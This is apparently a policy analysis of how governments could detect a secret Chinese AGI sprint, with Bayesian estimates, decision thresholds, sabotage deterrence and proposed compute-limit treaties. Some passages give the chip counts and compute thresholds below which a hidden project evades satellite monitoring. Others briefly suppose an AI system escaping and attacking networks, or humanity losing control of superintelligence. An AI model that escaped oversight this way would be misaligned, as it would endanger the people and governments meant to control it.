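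Spending data would be hard to interpret. China's new $138 billion venture capital fund has AI-powered robots among its main targets, but the total doesn't show how much of the money would help build AGI. It is also easier to detect the construction of new capacity from spending figures than to detect a government takeover of chips and engineers that companies already pay for.

When scientists suddenly stop publishing, it can be a sign of a secret project. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British journals had stopped printing work on nuclear fission. He concluded that the Allies were building a bomb and wrote to Stalin. His inference was good because physicists had no commercial reason to stop publishing all at once. AI developers do have a commercial reason for secrecy, so when Chinese laboratories keep their best models private, as some now do, the reason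 could be a sprint or simply that the models have become worth money.

Even the disappearance of a few hundred researchers would be hard to notice. Judging by the Carnegie study of conference authors, roughly 10,000 leading AI researchers work in China. If 200 joined a secret project, 2% of the names would be missing from the next conference, and many more authors than that skip a year for ordinary reasons. The identities of the missing people would be a better clue than their number, especially if most of the specialists in one important technique stopped publishing and left their employers in the same few months.

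### Informants and intercepted messages

A government can judge what another country could do from its chips and buildings, but it needs human sources or intercepted messages to learn what that country intends. For example, an engineer inside a Chinese company might know that officials had given one project first claim on the company's chips. That would be among the clearest signs of a state-led sprint, but it wouldn't be visible in satellite images.

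Scher and Thiergart expect whistleblower programmes and interviews to work well, because both have a long record in other fields and can check many different claims, from how a developer trains its models to how many chips a factory makes. But they are writing about countries that have agreed to some monitoring. Without an agreement, an informant in an authoritarian state risks prison or worse, so few people will volunteer. Those who do may know only one part of the project, and some will exaggerate to get money or asylum. Even the defectors who exposed the Soviet biological weapons programme arrived about 15 years after it had expanded.

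Intercepted messages could include orders, purchases and complaints about missed deadlines. But officials have to be careless enough to discuss the project over a channel the other side can read, so Koopmanschap and Barten do not estimate how small a project intercepts could find. Messages are also easy to over-interpret. A provincial official who promises Beijing that his city will reach AGI first may be planning a sprint or asking for a subsidy.

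Using several detection methods is better than using one, especially if they fail for different reasons, but many of them become less effective as a site gets smaller. A smaller site has less cooling equipment for satellites to detect, and it also employs fewer people, buys less and produces fewer documents. The projects that satellites miss are therefore often the ones that informants are least likely to know about.

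### Why better algorithms are the hardest part to see

A few people can invent a more efficient way to train a model without any new buildings or chip shipments, and the method may fit on a page. It also makes all other evidence about a project, such as its chip count, harder to interpret. Suppose American analysts correctly count 200,000 chips in a Chinese project, while the leading American project has 400,000 of the same kind. They would judge the Chinese project to be half as large. If the Chinese team has found a training method that is twice as efficient, the two projects are level, and the analysts could not tell from the chip count.

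Chinese developers have a particular reason to look for such methods, because they have fewer chips. Many of their models use only part of the network for each piece of text, which saves calculation. DeepSeek found a way to reduce the work of relating each word to the text before it. Moonshot AI and Alibaba store the numbers inside some models with much less precision, so the models need less memory and run faster. Outsiders know about these advances mainly because the companies published them. If the government told the companies to stop publishing, foreign analysts would lose sight of the kind of progress that China's chip shortage most encourages.

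More efficient algorithms can eventually make a project too small for satellites to find. If a dangerous capability takes 100,000 H100-equivalents today and better algorithms divide that requirement by three every year, it will take about 11,000 after two years, which is close to the limit for satellites, and about 3,700 after three. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore expect the search for hidden sites to fail before other forms of monitoring do. A government can continue to track the chips it already tracks, even if a project needs fewer of them.

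This argument is strongest for a project aiming for a fixed level of capability. A country trying to win a race would more likely keep all its chips and use the compute it saves to build a better model. It would also need compute to run experiments and large numbers of AI agents doing research. The site would then stay visible, but observers could underestimate what was happening inside it.

Jason Ross Arnold, a political scientist, made a broader version of this argument in a 2025 AI Frontiers article on deterrence and superintelligence. He argued that chips and data centres are a poor guide to how close a rival is to superintelligence, and that a breakthrough could come too quickly for spies to report it in time. He also warned that a government could make the opposite error and mistake ordinary work for a dangerous advance. His point about speed seems more serious, because better satellites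 and more informants can improve a slow estimate but do little about an advance that takes a laboratory from behind to ahead in a few weeks.

### How much it means to find nothing

A search that finds nothing is evidence against a sprint, and Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability given new evidence, shows how strong that evidence is. Suppose American analysts initially think there is a 20% chance that China is secretly sprinting, and that they would detect a sprint 80% of the time. In 100 such situations, China would be sprinting in 20, and the analysts would detect 16 of those sprints and miss four. They would also find nothing in the 80 situations without a sprint. So they would find nothing 84 times, and China would be sprinting in four of those cases, or about 5%.

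If the analysts would detect only half of all sprints, they miss ten instead of four. They then find nothing in 90 situations, and a sprint is under way in ten of those, or about 11%. In general, if the analysts start with a belief *p* that a sprint is under way and have a chance *d* of detecting one, the probability of a sprint after they find nothing is *p*(1 − *d*)/(1 − *pd*).

| Starting belief in a sprint | After finding nothing, with 80% detection | After finding nothing, with 50% detection |
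|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5% | 11% |
| 50% | 17% | 33% |

An analyst's starting belief matters at least as much as the quality of the search. Two analysts who read the same report of a search that found nothing could reasonably put the danger at 5% and 17%, because one began at 20% and the other at 50%. More reports of the same kind might not bring their estimates closer.

Nobody knows the true chance of detection, since a government cannot count the programmes it never found. An analyst who thinks that 80% and 20% are equally likely should use the average, 50%, which leaves an 11% probability that an undetected sprint is under way. An agency that used 80% because it trusted its satellites would be overconfident. Adding a second method helps only if it can find what the first one misses. Two independent methods that each detect half of all sprints reduce the remaining probability from 11% to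 6%, but if both depend on the site being large, it stays near 11%.

The example so far has no false alarms. Suppose the analysts would also wrongly report a sprint in 10% of the cases where there is none. Among the 100 situations, they would then raise 24 alarms, 16 real and eight false. Even with an optimistic detection rate of 80%, one alarm in three would be false.

Detection may also come too late. A watching government that has a 10% chance of detecting a sprint each month needs about 15 months to reach the 80% chance in the example. After six months, its chance is only 47%. If a few months' lead can be decisive, as many advocates of a sprint believe, the chance of detection in the first six months is the one that matters.

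### The evidence on whether China is sprinting

The 20% in the example is invented. To make a real estimate, analysts have to judge what China's leaders want, and most public evidence suggests they are not trying to reach AGI as quickly as possible.

Chan told Congress in April 2026 that Chinese policymakers aim to use AI to improve a wide range of industries and services, rather than to achieve AGI. In this account, China is running several races at once: to make models cheaper to run, to get people everywhere to use them, and to put AI into robots, cars and other machines. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races*, published a month earlier, attributes this approach to the government's priorities and the limits on what Chinese companies can buy. The Wire China, a magazine about the Chinese economy, also finds that most of the country's influential policy advisers doubt AGI is imminent,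 and that its top leaders have not made AGI a national priority.

Spending levels fit the view that China is not sprinting toward AGI. In 2026 four American companies planned to spend $650 billion, about 36 times Alibaba's yearly average. China's treatment of foreign chips also fits this view, and is probably better evidence than any speech. When the United States agreed to sell the H200, Beijing limited imports to help its own chip industry. A government that expected the next year or two to decide everything would be unlikely to turn away compute while its developers were short of it. Chinese companies also continue to release very capable models for anyone to download, and the government could stop these releases if it believed the models were close to a decisive weapon.

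China has one programme that resembles a sprint, but its goal is to make chips. Chan calls it "Manhattan Project-like", and China's latest five-year plan calls for "extraordinary measures" to overcome American controls. The programme began in earnest as a response to those controls, so it is little evidence of a sprint to AGI. It would still provide much of what a later AGI sprint needed, and other countries would get less warning of one because China would no longer have to buy the hardware abroad.

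#### The same robots, read two ways

Researchers at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) argue that AGI has a larger place in Chinese policy. In a 2025 study, William Hannas and colleagues described an effort in Wuhan to spread AI through the city's factories, businesses and public administration. They see the effort as a state-backed path to AGI, in which AI becomes more general by learning from the physical world. The director of the state-supported Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence has also called for China to treat AGI as it once treated nuclear weapons and satellites.

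CSET and Brookings both describe a government that puts AI into machines and collects data from them, but they partly disagree about what this means. Chan sees it as industrial policy that suits a country with strong factories, while Hannas and colleagues think it could also lead to AGI. If they are right, analysts who look for a Chinese copy of OpenAI could be looking in the wrong places. But a state can support AGI research for decades without sprinting, and the institute director's appeal is some evidence that the government had not yet given AGI the priority a sprint would require.

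The same reasoning applies to an academic's warning that China can't afford to lose a "knockout game" with the United States. *Why AI race with US is a 'knockout game'* (Zhou, 2026) reported the warning in July. The academic wanted China to overhaul a research system whose rigid targets discourage new ideas. People seldom campaign for a crash programme that is already running, though an academic outside government might not know about a secret one.

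#### The *Qiushi* article

In November 2026 the Communist Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, warned that AI could go through an "intelligence explosion", develop goals that conflict with human expectations and threaten human survival. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy, called this the strongest language on the subject in such an authoritative outlet. Table.Media's *National security* (2026) notes that the Party generally treats *Qiushi* articles as political guidelines. Some readers may still take this article as the journal's own view. The article does not call for slower development.

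The article is evidence that Chinese leaders have heard of superintelligence and don't dismiss it as science fiction, but it is much weaker evidence of what they will do. Leaders who believe in an intelligence explosion might try to avoid one or hurry to have one before the United States does, as Tan's model predicts for a state that trusts its own precautions more than its rival's.

A September essay by China's minister of state security was similarly ambiguous. It listed six main risks from AI, including a threat to the political regime, while Beijing dismissed American calls to slow down (Rao, 2026, *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development*). A party that sees AI as a danger to its rule has reason to be careful, but also to put the technology under tighter state control. Its refusal to slow down is weak evidence of a sprint, because a country that is behind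 has little to gain from a pause that preserves the other side's lead.

Statements from Chinese companies are clearer evidence of faster development. Zhipu wants its next model to train itself completely, and Tencent's chief AI scientist has called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build better AI, "a very plain idea". To jacquesthibs, Chinese companies seem to take AGI increasingly seriously, but not superintelligence. If so, they have a strong commercial reason to move quickly but less reason to think that whoever gets there first will dominate everyone else, which fits an ordinary race among companies better than a national sprint.

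#### A complex near Beijing

In January 2025 the Financial Times reported that China was building a military command centre on a site of about 1,500 acres southwest of Beijing. Satellite images showed deep excavations, which military experts took to be for bunkers. The idea that the complex might also house a secret AI project is speculation, but what the satellites can see is consistent with it. A wartime headquarters and an AI project that feared spies or an attack would both need guarded underground rooms, reliable power, cooling and secure communications.

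If China would be equally likely to build such a complex with or without a sprint, an analyst who put the chance of a sprint at 20% should not change that estimate after seeing the photographs. If the complex were twice as likely with a sprint, the estimate would rise to 33%. Even that increase would require evidence that a headquarters does not explain, such as deliveries of AI chips or the arrival of researchers who train large models.

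The public evidence suggests that a Chinese state-led sprint is unlikely in late 2026. The import limits and open releases are the strongest evidence, because both require China to give up something that a sprinting government would want to keep. But Beijing could reverse these policies within weeks. They are also weaker evidence against a small project, which a government could hide while the rest of the industry carried on as usual.

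### The CIA's briefings for AI companies

American officials also have secret evidence and have begun to share some of it. On December 8, 2026, The Washington Post reported that the CIA was giving leading American AI companies top-secret intelligence and analysis about Chinese AI. According to *The CIA is now briefing OpenAI, Anthropic and Google* (Jacobs, 2026), one current and two former officials confirmed the programme. Officials named OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Elon Musk's AI company, but the Post could not confirm which of them take part or how detailed the briefings are. The CIA declined to comment.

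A new unit runs the briefings, which cover China's AI strategy, where its work is advancing or struggling, and which American technologies its spies want. They depart from a long-standing American policy against using intelligence to help particular companies compete. President Obama banned collection for that purpose in 2014, and President Biden stated in a 2022 order that collecting foreign trade secrets to give American companies a commercial advantage is "not a legitimate objective". The CIA would not explain how the programme fits with Biden's order. The day after the report, China's foreign ministry said it was "gravely concerned" and accused American agencies of stealing trade secrets (Stan, 2026, *China 'gravely concerned' by report of CIA intelligence for US AI labs*).

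The programme could improve the government's estimates if the government and companies share information with each other. An intelligence officer may not know whether an intercepted remark about a training method describes a breakthrough or a routine change, while an engineer at a leading company could often tell. Companies also see attempts to copy their models, and these attempts reveal what Chinese developers still lack.

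AI companies could also distort estimates of China's progress. To varying degrees, they want chip controls, government contracts and freedom from regulation, and a strong Chinese rival is a good argument for each. The Air Force had a similar incentive during the missile gap. An executive who hears in secret that China is catching up may also speed up development without being able to tell employees why, and outsiders would have no way to check the claim. Because the companies would all be reacting to the same few reports, outsiders could mistake five hurried laboratories for five independent judgements that China was catching up.

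If Chinese officials believe that every secret the CIA obtains goes to OpenAI and its competitors, they have a commercial as well as a military reason to restrict publications, travel and foreign contacts. The CIA could then learn less, and American analysts might interpret the new secrecy as preparation for a sprint.

### How analysts could see the signals and misread them

Most of the signals in the AGI race have an innocent explanation, which makes it easy to count one fact several times. Suppose an analyst who puts the probability that China is sprinting towards AGI at 20% notices five developments there: new chip factories, new data centres full of domestic chips, large subsidies, secrecy about production, and engineers moving to state-backed companies. Each seems twice as likely if China is sprinting as if it isn't. If the analyst treats them as independent, the probability rises to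 89%. But all five could follow from the drive to make chips at home. In that case they amount to a single piece of evidence, and the probability should be about 33%.

The same arithmetic can also lead analysts to miss a sprint. An analyst who separately explains away each of the five developments stays at 20%, even if the developments really are independent. The Soviet atomic bomb surprised the CIA after its analysts had explained away good evidence this way. To judge which error they are closer to making, analysts have to understand how the developments are connected, which requires people who know Chinese industrial policy as well as people who can read satellite images.

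Language also causes errors. Some Chinese readers understand the term that *Qiushi* used for an intelligence explosion as a looser "intelligence burst", which could mean little more than rapid progress. An American analyst who saw only the more dramatic translation might conclude that the Party had adopted Silicon Valley's picture of superintelligence. Chinese analysts face a worse problem, because anyone who took Washington's new label, "Super Intelligence", in its older sense would think that a US government website had announced an American sprint.

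Analysts also tend to look for their own country's version of a programme. The leading American companies train very large language models in enormous data centres, so American analysts searching for a Chinese sprint naturally look for enormous data centres first. They could overlook a project that relied on more efficient methods, on robots or on many small sites. They could also raise a false alarm over a cluster that a Chinese company had built to run its shopping and video services.

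A sprint might not have a clear beginning. The government could ask companies to share some chips, then to report their results, then to send their best people to a joint laboratory. Each step would resemble something that China or the United States had already done for ordinary reasons. In the United States, export officials would probably notice the chip sharing, intelligence officers the reports, and universities the missing researchers. Each group could correctly judge that what it saw was unremarkable, and the sprint could be well under way before anyone compared their observations.

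## Deciding whether to rush when the rival's plans are unknown

A government that doesn't know whether its rival is rushing to build AGI can make two mistakes. It can rush when the rival isn't rushing, which causes harm *F*, mainly the extra danger that comes from haste. Or it can fail to rush when the rival is, which causes harm *M*, mainly the harm the rival could do with a decisive advantage.

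Suppose a government loses *F* if it sprints when the rival is not sprinting, and *M* if it waits when the rival is. If *p* is the probability that the rival is sprinting, the expected loss is (1 − *p*)*F* from sprinting and *pM* from waiting. Sprinting is better when *p* is greater than *F*/(*F* + *M*). This threshold is 50% if the two losses are equal and 10% if *M* is nine times *F*.

### The threshold for an advocate and for a sceptic

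Suppose losing control of superintelligence is a loss of 100. An advocate of sprinting might think haste raises the chance of losing control by five percentage points, so *F* is 5. The advocate might also think a missed Chinese sprint has an even chance of giving China a decisive advantage, and that such an advantage would be 90% as bad as losing control. *M* is then 45, and the threshold is 10%.

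A sceptic would choose different numbers. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) reports that many experts see about a 10% chance of AI causing human extinction. If a sprint doubled that risk, *F* would be 10. The sceptic might agree with Bauschard that the danger of a Chinese lead is "more asserted than demonstrated", and think a missed sprint has only a one-in-ten chance of leading to an outcome half as bad as losing control. *M* would then be 5, and the threshold would be 67%.

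In the earlier example, analysts who started with a 20% probability of a sprint and found no sign of one ended at 5% or 11%, depending on how good their search was. The advocate would wait at 5% and sprint at 11%, while the sceptic would wait at both. Even an alarm would only just bring the sceptic to the threshold for sprinting, because one alarm in three was false. The two could therefore disagree about what to do even if they held the same view of China's plans.

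### Where the rule breaks down

Haste is at least as dangerous when the rival is sprinting as when it isn't, but the rule counts the harm from haste only when the rival isn't. If sprinting does harm *F* either way, it makes sense only when *p* is greater than *F*/*M*. This barely changes the advocate's threshold, but the sceptic would never sprint, because by the sceptic's estimates sprinting does more harm than the Chinese victory it is supposed to prevent.

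A sprint can also fail or provoke the rival into sprinting. Let *s* be the chance that a sprint prevents the harm from a real rival, *q* the chance that a needless sprint provokes a race, and *R* the further loss from that race. The threshold becomes (*F* + *qR*)/(*sM* + *qR*). The table adds these corrections one at a time, with *s* and *q* at 50% and *R* at 10.

| Assumptions | Advocate's threshold | Sceptic's threshold |
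|---|---|---|
| Simple rule | 10% | 67% |
| Haste is dangerous even if the rival is real | 11% | Never sprint |
| The sprint also has only a 50% chance of working | 22% | Never sprint |
| A needless sprint also has a 50% chance of provoking a race | 36% | Never sprint |

With all the corrections, even the advocate would need considerably more evidence of a Chinese sprint than the public record contains.

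The rule also sets no limit on the danger that fear of a rival can justify. A government that considers a rival's victory as bad as extinction, and thinks it 50% likely unless it rushes, would accept almost 50 extra percentage points of extinction risk to prevent it. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) warns that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control for this reason. The paper recommends that governments stay close to Compton's limit of three in a million.

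Finally, the rule describes a single choice, as if a government could sprint now and stop when it learned more. General Groves did not stop when British intelligence reported that Germany had no serious bomb programme. Marsh, in *Early US policy priorities for AGI*, a guest post for the AI Futures Project, sees four ways for a race between the United States and China to end, all of them bad:

- The United States builds a decisive advantage and imposes its will on China.
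- It hands control to AI systems that may not share human goals.
- China sees one of these coming and escalates, perhaps to a world war.
- The two countries make a deal after all, but after years of hostile chip production, which makes it harder to check.

A government that waits can still sprint later, though from further behind. Near the threshold, this is a reason to wait.

### Better intelligence before committing

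Better intelligence moves *p* towards zero or 100%, but it is useful only if it could change the decision. Suppose the advocate starts at 20% and uses the simple rule. The expected loss is 0.8 × 5 = 4 from sprinting at once and 0.2 × 45 = 9 from waiting whatever happens. Now suppose a search would detect 80% of real sprints and raise a false alarm in 10% of cases where the rival isn't sprinting. Sprinting only after an alarm would reduce the expected loss from 4 to 2.2.

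If the search detected only half of all sprints, finding nothing would leave the probability that the rival is sprinting at 12%, still above the advocate's threshold. The advocate would sprint whatever the analysts found, so the search would be a waste of money.

If a rival is rushing, it gains months while analysts look for evidence. A government can avoid much of this delay by searching before a crisis. Marsh expects American intelligence agencies to be able to find a large share of the world's AI chips without foreign help. IFP, a Washington think tank, wants the agencies to collect and analyse more information about foreign AI development. It also recommends at least $84 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's testing body, which would advise senior officials directly.

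The government also needs people who can understand the results. Marsh thinks that only a handful of people in the federal government understood the prospect of AGI in 2025, and proposes a small joint committee of Congress with its own expert staff and the power to summon the heads of AI companies. None of these measures depends on China keeping a promise, but China can still mislead the analysts, as the Soviet air force did by flying the same ten bombers past observers more than once.

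### Preparing to sprint without starting

A country that could start a sprint quickly would lose less if it discovered a rival's sprint late. If preparation halved the advocate's *M* to 22.5, the threshold under the simple rule would rise from 10% to 18%. The government could then keep waiting despite some evidence that would otherwise have led it to sprint.

Such preparations could include a law allowing the government to combine companies' compute, or better ways to sabotage a rival's data centres. Marsh is wary of both. They would worsen China's prospects in a race and so give it more reason to make a deal. But they would also make racing more attractive to Washington, and China could easily mistake them for the start of a sprint.

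Some preparations would help with an agreement as well as a sprint, which makes them less threatening. Marsh recommends two:

- **A chip registry:** The government would record the location and owner of every AI chip above a certain speed. At home, it could probably use the Defense Production Act to demand the information. Abroad, it would start with intelligence and could later compare its records with China's.
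- **Inference-only data centres:** Engineers would develop equipment that lets a data centre run approved models but not train new ones. The government would test it on small sites and train a few thousand installers and auditors.

The second idea is meant to reduce opposition from AI companies, which would fight any agreement that made them unplug their chips but might accept one that let them keep selling access to existing models. The equipment needed for this does not yet exist in a form that a suspicious rival would trust, so Marsh wants public money spent on developing it now.

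Neither measure requires China to keep its word. If China began rushing to build AGI, the US government could check the registry to see what compute it could use, and it could leave the equipment uninstalled.

### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues think that states can deter each other from rushing to build AGI, even without an agreement. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which neither side attacks because the other would retaliate. Under MAIM, a state that makes an aggressive bid for dominance through AI can expect its rivals to sabotage the project. The rivals might begin with cyberattacks that quietly spoil training runs, and could escalate to bombing data centres.

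Rivals have a reason to do this whether they expect the project to succeed or fail. Success would give its owner power over them, and a loss of control would endanger everyone. Under the decision rule, the threat favours waiting. It lowers *M*, because a rival's sprint is less likely to succeed, and raises *F*, because a sprint at home would invite an attack.

Hendrycks and colleagues believe that the United States and China are already in this position. They think the Manhattan Project that the US-China commission recommended would need a large compound that satellites could easily find and missiles could hit. They do not expect China to wait while the United States finishes the project.

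Sabotage has to come before a sprint succeeds, so the saboteur must find the project and judge how close it is to success. Nuclear deterrence does not require this, because it punishes an attack that everyone can see. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend more transparency about data centres, clear warnings about which actions would bring which response, and building the sites far from cities. These measures would help with a large, openly built project, but much less with one that was spread over small sites or had pulled ahead through a better algorithm. MAIM is therefore weakest against a secret sprint, which is the case in which a government most needs it.

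False alarms are also more dangerous under MAIM. A government that wrongly believes a rival is sprinting to build AGI would waste money on its own sprint, and might also attack an ordinary commercial data centre in a country with nuclear weapons.

It is uncertain whether leaders would carry out the threat. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. But it did not attack, and China tested a bomb in 1964. Striking China now would be far riskier. The threat could still deter a government from sprinting, since fear that its rival might act is enough, and covert sabotage is easier to order than an air strike. Marsh expects sabotage to gain much less time than a deal would and sees a real danger of world war.

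### Agreements with verification

An agreement to stop could remove the reason to rush, but only if each side could verify that the other had stopped. Hendrycks and colleagues call a treaty without verification "toothless". Armies want the abilities that would trigger a halt, and each side would keep working for fear that the other was secretly doing the same.

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute designed their November 2025 proposal around the problem of not knowing a rival's plans. The United States and China would lead a coalition that halts progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades. The coalition would ban any training run of more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would be unrestricted. DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train,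 so the ban would stop anyone from training another model on that scale, though people could keep using existing models.

To enforce the limits, the coalition would find existing chips, track new ones from the factory, and forbid anyone to keep more than 16 H100-equivalents outside a monitored site. Inspectors would at first have continuous physical access to the chips. A small company or university could keep 16 H100s without much danger, because at half their maximum speed they would take about four years to reach the banned size.

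#### What a cheat could do

A hidden site with 10,000 H100-equivalents, roughly the smallest that satellites reliably find, could exceed the limit in under three days. But exceeding the limit would not by itself produce superintelligence. A training run a thousand times the limit would take the same site more than six years, giving other countries time to find it.

Better algorithms would shorten that time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed for a given ability falls by two-thirds each year. After three years of such progress, the six-year run would take less than three months. They therefore want to ban both large training runs and research that makes general AI more capable. They think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for this research, so the coalition could monitor it through interviews, informants and intelligence.

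The research ban is the hardest part of the proposal to accept because it would restrict ordinary scientific work and give governments a power to monitor researchers that they could abuse. Scher and colleagues reply that without a halt, perhaps one to ten people could end up controlling superintelligence, which would be a greater threat to freedom. This argument is reasonable if superintelligence is near, but weak if it is decades away.

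The agreement could survive some cheating. It would make evidence of cheating much clearer, because an undeclared cluster would be a violation whatever its owner used it for. The coalition could impose sanctions and, if those failed, disrupt the project, so the plan ultimately relies on something like MAIM. Scher and colleagues admit that a secret state project could still defeat the agreement, and that no government yet has the political will to sign it.

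The United States and China could start with a smaller agreement. Marsh suggests that they tell each other about their progress and inspect each other's large data centres, without agreeing to any limits. If China hid a project elsewhere, the United States would have given up some secrecy but none of its ability to respond. Both governments would also gain practice in inspection before there are many more chips to track.

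### Proposals in Washington

The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* in July 2026 asked for tools like these. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out that they did not ask anyone to stop or pause. Willison lists Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, among the signatories. The request commits nobody to slow down, so China has no promise to break. Its value depends on whether the tools could detect a country breaking such a promise if one were made later.

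#### Amodei's plan and the charge of regulatory capture

On November 30, Amodei outlined a federal law for frontier developers that would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the companies. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that the government could also block training or releases, and that a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one. Amodei still opposes a pause, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". He wants the United States to seek coordination with China while keeping its export controls.

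The law would not bind China, so the plan would still work in the United States if China raced ahead. But waiting would shorten the American lead. Gould and Bostock estimate that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by 126 days, or about four months. That would erase all of a three-month lead but less than half of a ten-month lead. The actual loss might be smaller, because Chinese developers who learn from American models would also have to wait for them.

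David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that large companies would use regulation to shut out competitors. He argued that big laboratories can absorb the fixed costs of compliance, while businesses that build many small custom models cannot. This is a serious objection to regulating every model, but Congress could address much of it by covering only the most expensive frontier models. VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates also worry about smaller models that anyone can download and modify, so exempting those models would leave some dangers unaddressed.

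Suspicion of Anthropic's motives is reasonable. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees that commercial competition is dangerous but points out that Anthropic is winning it, and asks whether the industry should police itself. These are reasons to give the decisions to a public regulator, as Amodei's November plan partly does.

*Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Sacks prefers to rely on product liability. The threat of lawsuits can make a company careful about harms it could afford to pay for, but it is a poor deterrent to a catastrophe that would bankrupt the company or leave nobody able to sue.

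#### The bills in Congress

By early December, Congress had passed none of the four main proposals. The AI policy publication Transformer compared three of them that month, and Reason had described the fourth in November.

| Proposal | Main provisions | Effect if China raced ahead |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, from Representative Lori Trahan | A regulator that can block dangerous models, but no binding federal safety standards | Little loss of speed unless the regulator blocked a model |
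| MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff | Government approval before the release of an advanced model | Releases could slow, but companies could keep using models internally |
| SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft | Evaluators inside companies, liability for models' unintended actions, and possible limits on the growth of capabilities | The government could choose not to impose the limits |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar | A ban on superintelligence and a pause in advanced AI development | China would probably overtake the United States |

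The SAFE AI Act comes closest to controlling the pace of a race, but most of its measures would not start for 18 months, which is longer than any current estimate of the American lead. The Sanders and Casar bill depends most on what China does. Scher and colleagues, who want a worldwide halt, estimated in 2025 that if only the United States paused, a Chinese company might catch up in only about six months.

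The three regulatory proposals would leave stronger state laws in place. In June, Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte had proposed overriding state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Democrats will take control of both houses of Congress in January, which improves the chances of a stricter law, but Trump could veto it.

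### Talks between the United States and China

In September 2026, around the time of a Chinese state visit, the White House announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for reporting incidents. Amodei welcomed the channel. It could be useful even between governments that distrust each other. If an American AI system escaped and attacked Chinese networks, Washington would want Beijing to know quickly that nobody had ordered the attack. But the channel would not reveal a secret rush to build AGI, because a government hiding one would not report it.

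Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, as the columnist Catherine Thorbecke reported in December. China said in its account that AI should stay "always under human control". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had agreed to keep people involved in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America found no such agreement in the written statements.

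Cheating would be easy because none of the reported terms includes inspections. The promise of human control would not stop a country from building AGI as fast as possible while claiming that people were in charge throughout. A commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai interprets Anthropic's idea of a pause as requiring both countries to take part, with effective verification.
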